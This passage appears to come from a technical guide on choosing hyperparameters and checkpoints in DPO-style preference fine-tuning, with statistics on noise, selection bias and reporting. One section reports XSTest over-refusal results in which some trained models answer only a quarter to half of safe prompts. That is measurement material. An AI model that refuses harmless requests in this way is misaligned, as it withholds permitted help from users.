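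With a budget of about two full runs, none of the algorithms did detectably better than random search, because the budget ran out before they could learn much from earlier results. CQR, for example, starts with five random configurations. With nine runs in total, it would use earlier results to choose only four of them, and it would have to wait for results before choosing each one. A developer with a budget that small loses little by using a coarse grid with partial runs, which is also easier to run in parallel.

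## Choosing a checkpoint within a run

After choosing a configuration, a developer still has to choose among the run's checkpoints. The simplest option is to keep the last one. The developer can also keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, keep the one that does best on a behavioural measure, or average the weights of several checkpoints.

*Don't stop me now* (2026) distinguishes two ways of using a validation measure. In post-hoc selection, the developer completes the planned run and then picks the best of all the saved checkpoints. In early stopping, a rule ends the run, and the developer picks from the checkpoints saved up to that point. The usual rule stops the run after a set number of evaluations without improvement, called the patience. Early stopping saves compute, but a misleading measure may end the run before it reaches its best checkpoint.

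### Early stopping on validation loss

At least one commercial tuning service, Together AI's, offers optional early stopping on validation loss for DPO. The company's documentation page *Early stopping* gives a default patience of two evaluations. Any decrease in loss counts as an improvement, and the first evaluation does not count towards the patience. In the page's example, a customer plans 120 updates with an evaluation every 12. The loss is lowest at update 48 and does not improve at updates 60 and 72, so the service stops the run, makes the checkpoint from update 48 the final model, and refunds the unused updates.

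For DPO, this rule would have stopped Barla and colleagues' runs too early and the one-epoch run by Chen, Malladi and colleagues too late. With a small validation file, a little noise in two evaluations is also enough to end a run.

The rule is safer for narrow supervised tasks like those O'Neill and colleagues studied, where lower loss usually went with better answers. A DPO customer can leave the rule off and test the intermediate checkpoints instead. According to Together AI's *Preference fine-tuning*, the service also reports reward accuracy, KL divergence and the log-probabilities of both responses.

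### How win rate changes during a run

In 2024, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues published the first systematic account of over-optimisation in methods that train directly on preference pairs. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose loss falls linearly until the scaled margin reaches 1 and is zero after that. For each loss, they trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters for one epoch with seven values of β. They evaluated four intermediate checkpoints and the final one by measuring win rates on 256 held-out forum posts.

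With all three losses, win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model grew. In the 6.9-billion-parameter runs with the loosest constraints, win rate peaked a quarter of the way through the epoch, near update 180, soon after the 150-update learning-rate warm-up ended. The two smaller models also tended to get worse after the first quarter of the epoch.

Model size and loss function both affected the decline. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL divergences than the larger ones and began to deteriorate almost immediately. IPO generally stayed closer to the reference model than DPO or SLiC, and the largest IPO model showed little or no over-optimisation.

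Rafailov and colleagues described the rise and fall with a formula that Gao and colleagues had found for RLHF:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here a and b are constants fitted to the data. The formula had about half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, though a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as the formula. If R is the gain over the starting model, the formula implies that a checkpoint achieves a share u(1 − ln u) of the maximum gain, where u is the ratio of the checkpoint's d to the value of d at the peak.

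| KL divergence relative to the peak | Share of the maximum gain |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 85% |
| One half | 95% |
| Equal | 100% |
| Double | 92% |
| Four times | 61% |
| 7.4 times | 0% |

The curve is fairly flat near the top, so a developer does not have to find the exact peak. Stopping at a quarter of the best KL divergence loses much less than continuing to four times that value. But the constants differ between models and datasets, so a developer cannot calculate the peak before measuring some checkpoints.

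Within each model size, neither the loss nor reward accuracy had a clear relationship with win rate, so neither could be used to find the peak. Rafailov and colleagues explain that a finite set of pairs does not determine a single model. In their example, there are three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data contains two contradictory pairs, one with A preferred to B and one with B preferred to A. A model that writes A and B equally often has the lowest possible loss, but so does a model that almost always writes C, which appears in neither pair.

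### What later experiments changed

Later experiments found the same rise and fall in larger models, but at different points in training. For *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Shi, Land and colleagues trained chat models of 7 and 35 billion parameters for up to one epoch with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss similar to SLiC's. They evaluated the models every 50 updates. A reward model scored the models' responses to 433 prompts and those of other chat models, and they converted the difference in scores into a win probability.

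A larger gap between the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses did not reliably improve the responses. In the DPO and IPO runs where the gap became very large, win probability fell after about 1,000 updates, roughly half an epoch. IPO resisted over-optimisation in the earlier experiments, but these runs show that it does not do so in every setting.

The best checkpoint also depended on the goal. Models that assigned a higher likelihood to the chosen responses did better on two tests of factual recall, but when that likelihood fell slightly, models wrote more varied text and often had higher win probabilities.

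Other runs peaked much later. Barla and colleagues' win rates rose for several epochs, and Zephyr's best model was trained for three. These runs used different datasets, learning rates and numbers of updates per epoch, so a rule such as "stop after a quarter of an epoch" would not transfer between them.

The exact positions of the peaks are also uncertain. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, and Rafailov and colleagues had only five checkpoints per run. Like Shi and colleagues, they used the same prompts to find each peak and measure its height, so part of that height is probably luck.

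### Selecting by generated answers in supervised fine-tuning

A peak in the curve is useful only if a developer can find it with a limited evaluation. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) tested this for SFT in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Their main set has 75 completed runs, mostly with LoRA, that trained models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics or common-sense questions. Each run used about 2,700 training examples and took 249 to 756 updates. They saved a checkpoint every 25 updates, which gave 10 to 31 checkpoints per run.

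The choice seemed to matter, since the best and worst checkpoints of a typical run differed by 3.5 percentage points in accuracy. Chang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing:

- Generated accuracy: each checkpoint answers the validation questions, and the one with the most correct answers wins.
- Agreement: for each question, the most common answer among the run's checkpoints counts as the reference answer, and the checkpoint that matches these answers most often wins. This needs no answer key.
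- Lowest loss: the checkpoint that gives the highest average log-probability to the tokens of the validation answers wins.

They then tested each selected checkpoint on separate questions and compared it with the last checkpoint of the same run. The table gives the average gain over the last checkpoint in percentage points, with 95% intervals. The mathematics runs had about 300 validation examples and the common-sense runs had 1,024.

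| Selection rule | Mathematics, 60 runs | Common sense, 12 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Generated accuracy | +0.01 (−0.33 to +0.35) | +0.09 (−0.06 to +0.22) |
| Agreement | +0.15 (−0.08 to +0.37) | +0.12 (−0.03 to +0.28) |
| Lowest loss | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) |

In mathematics, selecting checkpoints by the accuracy of generated answers beat selecting them by loss by 0.71 points, with an interval from 0.25 to 1.22. Nearly all of the difference arose because the checkpoints selected by loss were worse than the last one. Keeping the last checkpoint would have worked just as well as selecting by accuracy and needed no validation data.

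Selecting a checkpoint by generated accuracy could do harm when there were few validation examples. Using the full validation set instead of 32 examples improved the selected checkpoints by 0.32 points in mathematics and 0.87 in common sense. In the common-sense runs, selecting with 32 examples would therefore have given a checkpoint about 0.8 points worse than the last one on average. These runs are the strongest part of the evidence, because Chang and colleagues fixed their procedure before training and made every selection before looking at the test results.

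They also measured how much selecting a checkpoint by its score inflates that score. They split the test questions of the 75 runs into two halves, picked the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half, and scored it on both, repeating this for 200 different splits. The selected checkpoint beat the last one by 1.33 points on the half used for selection but by only 0.05 on the other half, so about 96% of the apparent gain was due to chance.

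The results do not rule out a benefit from selection. Selecting by generated accuracy gave an average gain in 9 of the 19 mathematics configurations and an average loss in the other 10, and some of the gains may be real. In a further test on 12 existing runs, with 1,024 distinct mathematics questions for validation, the gain over the last checkpoint was 0.35 points, with an interval from −0.36 to 1.34, so a large validation set could still bring a moderate benefit.

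### Whether the result applies to preference fine-tuning

Part of the result should carry over, because picking the highest of several noisy scores overstates how good the winner is under any measure. The overstatement is likely to be larger with win rates, since judges add errors that an exact answer key does not. Like most DPO runs, all the primary runs used a learning rate that fell linearly towards zero. The final updates are therefore small, so the last few checkpoints are nearly the same model and choosing among them gains little.

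The main reason for doubt is over-optimisation. The last checkpoint was hard to beat in runs where accuracy did not decline much towards the end, but preference fine-tuning can make a model much worse. Pipano and colleagues' summarisation model, for example, lost 17 points of win rate between the first and fourth epochs. A test on 300 prompts, with a standard error of about 3 points, would easily detect a loss of that size.

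How much checkpoint selection helps therefore depends on the length of the run. If the run ends near the peak, the checkpoints around the peak differ by less than a typical evaluation can measure, so keeping the last one is sensible. If the run is several times too long, an earlier checkpoint will be clearly better. Developers often do not know in advance whether a run is too long, so testing a few checkpoints is worthwhile even when the last one is usually best.

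### Signals from the training log

Researchers have chosen checkpoints using several quantities that take little compute to record at every checkpoint. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) trains on several preference datasets in sequence and, at each stage, keeps the checkpoint with the highest reward accuracy on held-out pairs. It first divides each log-probability by the response's length to stop long responses from dominating. Rafailov and colleagues' results give little reason to expect this rule to find the checkpoint with the best responses.

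The chosen response's reward has better support as a criterion for choosing a checkpoint, though only from one small study. In Tang's comparison of 16 DPO configurations, the overfitted model used the same learning rate and β as the best one but trained for 150 updates instead of 100. The extra training turned its chosen reward negative, and its score on banking tasks fell to 0.01. Tang selected and evaluated the models on the same benchmark, and reports the chosen reward for only three of the 16.

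Rafailov and colleagues' results contradict a strict rule that the chosen reward must stay positive. In their experiments, win rate first improved as the average chosen reward fell below zero, and declined only after it had fallen further. They argue that some fall is expected when the SFT stage has trained the reference model on the chosen responses. Those responses then resemble the reference model's own output, so

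$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_c] \approx \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so the average log-probability of the reference model's own answers can only fall as the model moves away from the reference. For example, if a model that gave two answers equally often now gives them 90% and 10% of the time, the average log-probability of its old answers drops by about 0.51. Tang's chosen actions came only from the agent's successful attempts. They were better than its typical output, so training could make them more likely.

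A developer should therefore watch how fast the chosen reward falls, and treat zero as a rough guide at most. The model can improve while the chosen reward declines slowly. If the chosen reward falls steeply while the margin keeps growing, the developer has reason to read some responses from that checkpoint.

Choosing the checkpoint with the largest margin makes sense in on-policy DPO, where the model writes new pairs throughout training, but not in ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset. On a fixed set of held-out pairs, the margin can keep growing long after the responses have started to get worse, so the checkpoint with the largest margin is often a late, over-optimised one. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, used on-policy DPO and kept the checkpoint with the largest margin. After that checkpoint, the margin dropped sharply because the model had begun to write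 nearly identical responses for both halves of each pair.

For PPO, Cha and Cho used the standard deviation of rewards to detect when the model's outputs lost diversity. At first the standard deviation and the average reward rose together. Later the standard deviation fell sharply while the average could still increase, and they confirmed that the model was repeating a few high-scoring sentences. They selected a checkpoint with a high average reward from before the standard deviation fell.

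This signal needs adjustment when a developer uses more than one prompt. Cha and Cho, whose models had at most 360 million parameters, generated all their text from the single prompt "The", so the spread of rewards directly reflected the variety of responses. Across many prompts, much of the spread comes from some prompts being harder than others. The developer should therefore sample several responses to each prompt, compute the standard deviation of their rewards, and average it across prompts. A fall in this average can mean that the responses have all become good rather than less varied, so the developer should also check whether they are near-copies of one another.

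Shi and colleagues propose tracking the entropy of the ten most probable next tokens at each position, which is high when the probability is evenly spread and low when one token dominates. In the DPO and IPO runs, the entropy rose and then fell, and its peak often coincided with the peak in win probability. In the hinge-loss runs, the entropy kept rising while the ten tokens' combined probability shrank and the output became more random. Shi and colleagues suggest stopping when the entropy falls below a threshold, but they do not give a value that would suit other models.

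### Averaging weights

A developer can also combine k checkpoints into a single model by averaging each weight:

$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i$$

Averaging the weights of several checkpoints produces a model that takes no more compute to run than a single checkpoint. Averaging can cancel some of the random variation between updates, especially if the learning rate was still high when the checkpoints were saved. It probably helps less at the end of a run with a decaying learning rate, because the last checkpoints are already similar.

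Chang and colleagues mention weight averaging as a related technique but did not test it. They cite Izmailov and colleagues (2018) and Wortsman and colleagues (2022), both published before DPO. Over-optimisation is a reason for caution when averaging checkpoints from preference fine-tuning, because if most of them come from after the peak, their average is likely to have the same faults. Averaging earlier and later checkpoints may give a model somewhere between them, but the developer has to test it like any other candidate.

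With LoRA, averaging the adapter files directly gives the wrong result. Each adapter stores two matrices whose product is the update, and multiplying the averaged matrices doesn't give the average update. For example, if the matrices were single numbers, two adapters might represent updates of 1 × 4 = 4 and 3 × 2 = 6. The average update is 5, but averaging the factors first gives 2 × 3 = 6. The developer should compute each full update first and then average the updates.

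### A procedure

The evidence supports keeping the last checkpoint by default and checking for a serious decline:

1. Save about ten checkpoints at regular intervals, plus one or two extra in the first quarter of the run if the learning rate is high or β is low. Keep the starting model as a candidate too.
2. Log the chosen and rejected log-probabilities and the KL divergence at each checkpoint. Generate responses to about 50 prompts and look for repetition, a jump in length or a loss of variety. Drop checkpoints that are obviously broken, then keep the last one and three or four others spread across the run.
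3. Have these models answer a fixed set of several hundred prompts with the same sampling settings. Compare each of them directly with the last checkpoint, using the behavioural measure chosen before training.
4. If an earlier checkpoint leads, compare it with the last one again on new prompts. With 500 new prompts, it should win more than about 54% of comparisons before it replaces the last checkpoint.

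The second comparison is necessary because even if four checkpoints are exactly as good as the last one, the highest-scoring of them will typically have a win rate of about 52% on 500 prompts by chance. For agents that must complete whole tasks, even the first comparison may take a lot of compute. Chen, Zhang and colleagues scored only four checkpoints in most of their runs for this reason.

If several neighbouring checkpoints beat the last one, the run was probably too long. The developer can keep the best of them or train again with a schedule that ends near that point. A new run may give a better model because its learning rate will fall to zero. The new model needs the same comparison, since a different schedule can also change when the best checkpoint occurs.

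## Reading the results of a grid search

The top-scoring configuration in a grid search may be better than the others or only luckier. If the developer plans to deploy the winning weights, they need to know whether that particular model is good, which they can check with new test prompts. If a favourable random seed produced better weights, the developer keeps the benefit. If they want to reuse the configuration, or to claim that β = 0.01 suits the data better than β = 0.04, they need new training runs to find out whether it would win again with another seed.

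### Sources of noise

Chance enters a measured score in four ways. Another sample of test prompts might have been easier or harder. The model usually samples its responses, so it would answer the same prompts differently a second time. The judge may give a different verdict on the same responses. The training run itself depends on a random seed, which sets the order of the data and, with LoRA, the initial adapter weights. For one training run tested on n prompts, with k responses per prompt and j verdicts per response, the variance of the score is roughly

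$$\sigma^2_{\text{seed}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{response}}}{nk} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{nkj}$$

Testing on more prompts reduces every source of error except the variation between seeds. Suppose different seeds give win rates with a standard deviation of 2 points. A test on 500 prompts adds a standard error of about 2.2 points, for a combined standard deviation of 3.0 points. With 5,000 prompts, the combined figure is still 2.1 points.

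Papers usually report a standard error calculated from the spread of results across prompts. It accounts for the choice of prompts, and also for random variation in responses and verdicts, because each prompt's result includes one sampled response and one verdict. It does not account for variation between training seeds or for a judge's systematic preferences, such as favouring long answers.

Some tests involve more randomness than others. Of the four chat benchmarks that Mahadik and colleagues used, only the Elo rating can change when the same model is evaluated again, because its responses and verdicts are both sampled. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) judged every pair of models twice, and the two models' win rates did not add up to 100%.

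Error bars can also mean different things within one paper. In Viano and colleagues' summary chart, they show the standard deviation across three starting models, while in the paper's other charts of win rates against GPT-4, they show variation across prompts. Mahadik and colleagues used the 25 seeds in their results for simulated searches, not for training.

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) measured the effect of the training seed in *PLC-DPO*. Their method, also called PLC-DPO, uses the margin during training to estimate whether each label is correct, reversed or close to a tie, and adjusts the loss accordingly. They trained PLC-DPO, ordinary DPO and ROPO (another method for noisy labels) with three seeds each. The table gives win rates against one fixed DPO model, with the standard deviation over seeds.

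| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | UltraFeedback | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.6% ± 2.7 | 46.9% ± 3.1 | 41.3% ± 7.8 |
| ROPO | 58.1% ± 0.9 | 55.8% ± 0.5 | 58.5% ± 2.5 |
| PLC-DPO | 59.4% ± 1.5 | 54.8% ± 1.6 | 66.3% ± 7.0 |

The fixed opponent was also trained with DPO, using one of the same three seeds as the DPO runs, so those runs should average about 50% against it. They averaged 41.3% on Vicuna, which suggests that the opponent was a lucky run. If the run with the matching seed tied with the opponent, the other two won only about 37% of comparisons. When a baseline is trained only once, luck in that run therefore affects every comparison with it.

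Vicuna has only 80 prompts, and that alone gives a standard error of about 5.5 points, so much of the spread there may be due to chance on individual prompts. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation.

### Paired comparison

When two models answer the same prompts, the developer should compare their scores prompt by prompt. Hard prompts lower both scores and easy ones raise both, and subtracting one score from the other cancels this shared variation. In the invented example below, configurations A and B are each scored against the same comparison model on 500 prompts.

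| | B wins | B loses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 200 | 60 | 260 |
| A loses | 35 | 205 | 240 |
| Total | 235 | 265 | 500 |

A's win rate is 52% and B's is 47%, each with a standard error of 2.2 points. Treating the two as independent gives the 5-point difference a standard error of 3.2, so it could easily be chance. But A and B had the same result on 405 prompts, and only the other 95 say anything about which is better. The paired standard error is

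$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{500}\left(\frac{60+35}{500} - 0.05^2\right)} \approx 1.9 \text{ points}$$

The difference is now 2.6 standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence that A is better on prompts of this kind. Pairing requires the results for each prompt, so developers should save them along with the averages. Pairing doesn't reduce the noise from training seeds.

A head-to-head win rate, in which the judge compares A's response with B's directly, is already a paired comparison. It suits a final choice between two or three candidates. For a whole grid, comparing each configuration with a common opponent takes less work, since testing every pair of nine configurations would take 36 head-to-head tests.

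### The bias from taking the maximum

The highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. If all the configurations are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 1.5 points, the best score exceeds the true level by the following amounts on average:

| Configurations | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 1.7 points |
| 9 | 2.2 points |
| 18 | 2.7 points |
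| 50 | 3.4 points |
| 198 | 4.1 points |

Shared prompts make the errors less independent, which reduces this spurious lead. If the errors of any two scores have a correlation of 0.5, the excess for nine configurations falls from 2.2 points to 1.6. Real differences between configurations also reduce it, because the winner then owes more of its lead to quality. A rough correction pulls each score towards the average of the grid:

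$$\text{corrected score} = \text{average} + \left(1 - \frac{s^2}{v}\right)(\text{score} - \text{average})$$

If the variance of the measured scores across configurations is no larger than the squared standard error of a single score, noise can explain the whole spread, and the best estimate of each configuration's true score is the average over all configurations.

Cawley and Talbot's classic paper, *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (2010), showed that a developer can overfit a validation score by choosing hyperparameters with it, much as a model overfits its training data. A selection signal therefore needs low variance as well as low bias. They also found that the resulting bias in reported performance could be as large as the differences between learning algorithms that researchers were trying to measure.

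The simplest remedy is to score the winner on a fresh test set, as Khorasani and colleagues did. Their best method had win rates of 68.0% and 65.3% against DPO on two sets of new prompts. Both are more than seven standard errors above 50%, so chance in the choice of prompts cannot explain them.

A developer with too little data for a separate test set can use nested validation instead. With five folds, the developer sets one aside, runs the entire search on the other four and scores the winner on the held-out fold. They repeat this for each fold and average the five scores. The average estimates how well a model chosen by the whole procedure tends to perform. Different winners in different folds suggest that the search cannot reliably identify the best configuration. Nine configurations take at least 45 training runs, so nested validation is practical only when runs are short. If only test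 prompts are scarce, the developer can avoid retraining by selecting on half of the prompts and scoring on the other half, as Chang and colleagues did for checkpoints.

### A sweep with a failed setting and a narrow peak

Viano and colleagues' ML-RDPO uses numerical ratings of the two responses as well as the preference label. To the DPO loss it adds the term

$$\frac{(\text{rating difference} - \beta \times \text{margin})^2}{2V}$$

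A smaller V gives the ratings more weight. Viano and colleagues tried five values of V on Zephyr-7B and measured win rates on AlpacaEval. The last column shows the lead of V = 1/100 over each other value in standard errors of the difference, assuming the scores are independent.

| V | Win rate | Standard error | Lead of V = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.43% | 0.54 | 13.2 |
| 1/10 | 17.68% | 1.40 | 2.8 |
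| 1/50 | 19.07% | 1.38 | 2.2 |
| 1/100 | 23.45% | 1.49 | |
| 1/200 | 19.59% | 1.40 | 1.9 |
| Starting model | 15.11% | 1.26 | 4.3 |

The caption names the starting model as the opponent, but the starting model's own win rate is 15%, and a model should win about half of its comparisons with itself. The opponent was probably GPT-4, as in most of the paper's other tests.

The run with V = 1 ended up far worse than the starting model, and the run with V = 1/100 ended up clearly better. The runs with V = 1/10, 1/50 and 1/200 scored within 2 points of one another, so their order means little.

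The lead of V = 1/100 over its neighbours is harder to judge. It is about two standard errors, which would be borderline evidence if the two settings had been chosen in advance, and is weaker evidence when 1/100 is picked as the highest of five. But if the four best settings were equally good, prompt noise would produce a gap as large as the 5.8 points between 1/100 and 1/10 only about 2% of the time. So some of the variation is probably not prompt noise, but it could come from the training seed rather than from V. If scores varied across seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the lead over 1/200 would be only 1.1 standard errors.

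A paired analysis would reduce the prompt noise, but the table doesn't contain the information needed for one. If results on the same prompts had a correlation of 0.5, the lead over 1/200 would be 2.7 standard errors before allowing for seeds. If we ignore seeds, applying the rough correction to the four best settings lowers the estimate for V = 1/100 from 23.5% to about 22.3%.

Viano and colleagues also present AlpacaEval results for Zephyr-7B among their main findings, so ML-RDPO's score there has some selection bias. They used the same V for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B without retuning it, which makes those results a better test. In their experiments with smaller models, they compared each method at the epoch with the highest win rate against the starting model, so each method's score is also a maximum over epochs.

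### Saturated measures and small groups

A measure cannot separate candidates if nearly all of them get a near-perfect score. Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to decide which instruction to follow when two conflict. Their hierarchy runs from platform policy at level 0 to tool outputs at level 4. The loss demands a larger margin for more serious conflicts:

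$$-\ln \sigma\bigl(\beta m - \alpha\,(j-i)(4-i)\bigr)$$

Here m is the margin, i is the level that should prevail and j is the level that conflicts with it. With the selected values, β = 0.1 and α = 0.3, the target margin is 48 when a tool output contradicts platform policy, but only 3 when it contradicts the user.

Bolliger and Jäger selected α and β by reward accuracy on held-out pairs, averaged over groups. Reward accuracy is the same whether a pair's margin is 3 or 48, although α exists to control the size of the margin. It is even less informative for small groups. In a group of 30 pairs, one pair changes the accuracy by 3.3 points, and a perfect score is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 10%.

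Their results on XSTest, a public test of excessive refusal, are an example of saturation. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process. The "gap only" version uses an offset of α(j − i), and the last model lacks the embeddings that mark each token's level in the hierarchy.

| Model | Refuses unsafe prompts | Answers safe prompts |
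|---|---|---|
| Full offset | 91.0% | 55.6% |
| Gap only | 97.0% | 53.5% |
| Standard DPO | 99.0% | 41.2% |
| No level embeddings | 100.0% | 26.5% |

On unsafe prompts, the last three models differ by at most six refusals out of 200. On safe prompts, the same models are 12 to 15 points apart at each step, with standard errors of a little over 4 points. A developer who looked only at unsafe prompts might therefore keep the model that refuses almost everything.

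Bolliger and Jäger also built their own test of 458 conflicts, with 33 to 68 for each of the ten pairs of levels. Averaged over the ten pairs, the model followed the right instruction 84% of the time with the full offset, 81% with standard DPO and 72% with the gap-only offset. The full offset's lead is about 4.5 standard errors over the gap-only offset but only one over standard DPO. Its largest lead over standard DPO for any pair, 35 correct answers out of 45 against 28, is still only 1.6 standard errors. The stronger evidence for the full offset comes from 994 harmless prompts, which that model refused about half as often as the standard DPO model did.

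### Jagged sweeps

Cho and colleagues varied six hyperparameters of PLC-DPO one at a time, retraining a 7-billion-parameter model for each value. The table gives the average win rate against DPO on UltraFeedback, AlpacaEval 2 and Vicuna, with the hyperparameter's value in brackets.

| Hyperparameter | Lowest value | Second | Third | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction temperature | 60.1% (0.35) | 55.7% (0.75) | 52.9% (1.0) | 56.5% (1.5) |
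| Tie temperature | 60.6% (0.85) | 59.1% (1.0) | 60.9% (1.3) | 62.9% (1.5) |
| Confidence power | 60.3% (0.5) | 58.2% (1.0) | 60.3% (1.5) | 60.8% (2.0) |
| Maximum correction | 55.0% (0.25) | 55.5% (0.5) | 55.3% (0.7) | 62.4% (0.95) |
| Warm-up share | 57.9% (0) | 61.6% (0.03) | 64.4% (0.15) | 59.1% (0.30) |
| Averaging decay | 58.7% (0.90) | 61.8% (0.95) | 61.9% (0.99) | 60.2% (0.995) |

A hyperparameter with a real optimum should usually give scores that rise to a peak and then fall, or that move steadily in one direction. Only the last two of the six rows do this, and if the four scores in each row were in random order, two rows would still have this shape on average.

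The scores also vary about as much as noise alone would make them vary. The standard deviations across seeds measured earlier for PLC-DPO were 1.5, 1.6 and 7.0 points on the three test sets. The average of the three would therefore have a standard deviation of about 2.4 points if the errors were independent and 3.4 if they were perfectly correlated. The 24 scores in the table have a standard deviation of 2.9. If all 24 settings were equally good and the noise were 2.4 points, the best score would average about 64.0%, close to the actual best of 64.4%.

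Some of the hyperparameters may still matter. The jump from about 55% to 62.4% at the strongest correction is the most likely to be a real effect, and retraining at that setting with two or three new seeds would test it. Vicuna has only 80 prompts but a third of the weight in the average, and it contributes about 90% of the variance if the errors are independent. Weighting the test sets by their precision would make the sweeps less noisy.

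Cho and colleagues conclude more cautiously that PLC-DPO's advantage doesn't depend on one favourable setting. The sweeps support this much better than they support any ranking of the settings, because all 24 settings beat DPO. The size of the advantage is less certain. The default recipe averages 58.3% in the sweeps but 65.7% in the paper's main results, which use the same base model and test sets. This gap is as large as the widest range in the table, and a different preset, DPO opponent or training run could account for it.

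### Plateaus, peaks and edges

A small change in learning rate or β usually has a small effect, so the best result in a grid search is more believable when neighbouring configurations also score well. If a sweep over five learning rates gave win rates of 51%, 55%, 56%, 55% and 52%, the middle rate would be a safe choice even if its true score were slightly below its neighbours'. If the win rates were 51%, 52%, 57%, 51% and 52%, the developer should retrain the middle configuration before trusting the peak. A narrow peak can be real, especially when the grid is coarse, but it is less useful because a small change in the data or the model might remove the benefit.

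Fitting a smooth surface to all the scores reduces the influence of a single lucky run, compared with picking the highest score. Mahadik and colleagues fitted a quadratic function of log learning rate and log β at each model size and read off the preferred learning rate. But a quadratic in two variables has six coefficients, and the two smallest models had only ten configurations each, so the fit could not average away much noise.

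If the best configuration is on the edge of the grid, values beyond that edge are worth testing, but one such result is weak evidence that the optimum lies outside the grid. Eight of the nine configurations in a three-by-three grid are on an edge, so a configuration picked at random would be there 89% of the time. A repeated pattern is much stronger evidence. In Mahadik and colleagues' UltraFeedback experiments, the best configuration used the highest of three learning rates at all five model sizes. The chance of this would be about 1 in 243 if the winners were random and independent, but the five sizes are not fully independent because they share data and benchmarks.

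### Whether the winner survives resampling

Resampling the prompts shows how easily a different configuration could have won. The developer draws a new set of prompts from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, recalculates every configuration's score on that set, and records the winner. Repeating this a thousand times gives the share of draws that each configuration wins. If the leader is ahead of a rival by one standard error of the paired difference, it will beat that rival in about 84% of draws. If it is ahead by two standard errors, it will win about 98%.

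Mahadik and colleagues resampled benchmarks instead of prompts, and the configuration that originally scored best did so again in 48% to 94% of the draws, depending on the group of benchmarks and the model size. They compare this with the 11% expected from a random choice, which is too lenient a baseline because each draw reuses the scores that put the winner on top. If nine configurations were equally good on average and differed only through random noise on each benchmark, the original winner would still score best in roughly 40% to 50% of draws. A rate near 50% is therefore weak evidence that the winner is better, while 94% is strong evidence that its lead doesn't depend on the particular mix of benchmarks.

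Neither kind of resampling accounts for variation between training seeds. To measure it, the developer can retrain the two or three best configurations with new seeds and compare them on new prompts. The average should exclude the original runs, because the configurations were selected for those runs' high scores. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds, then with three new runs per configuration, the difference between two configurations has a standard error of about 1.6 points from seeds alone. The developer could detect a difference of 4 or 5 points fairly reliably, but not one of 1 or 2. When the best configurations are that close, the developer can choose the one with the lowest KL divergence or the one in the middle of a plateau.

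### What to report

A reader can judge a tuned result only if the report includes the following information:

- **The grid:** every value of every hyperparameter, including values added after the first results, and whether the winner was on an edge.
- **The number of runs:** the total for each method, including failed and abandoned runs, and the number of checkpoints considered per run. The likely bias in the best score depends on these numbers.
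- **The selection signal:** the exact measure and how it combines several tests, along with the judge model, the opponent and the sampling settings.
- **The selection data:** which prompts or pairs guided the choice, how many there were, and whether any of them also contribute to the final result.
- **The seeds:** how many training runs each configuration and each baseline had, and what any error bar measures.
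- **The losing scores:** the full table with standard errors, and preferably the result for every prompt. Viano and colleagues' table of all five settings made it possible to see that one had failed and three were about equal, which the winning score alone would have hidden.
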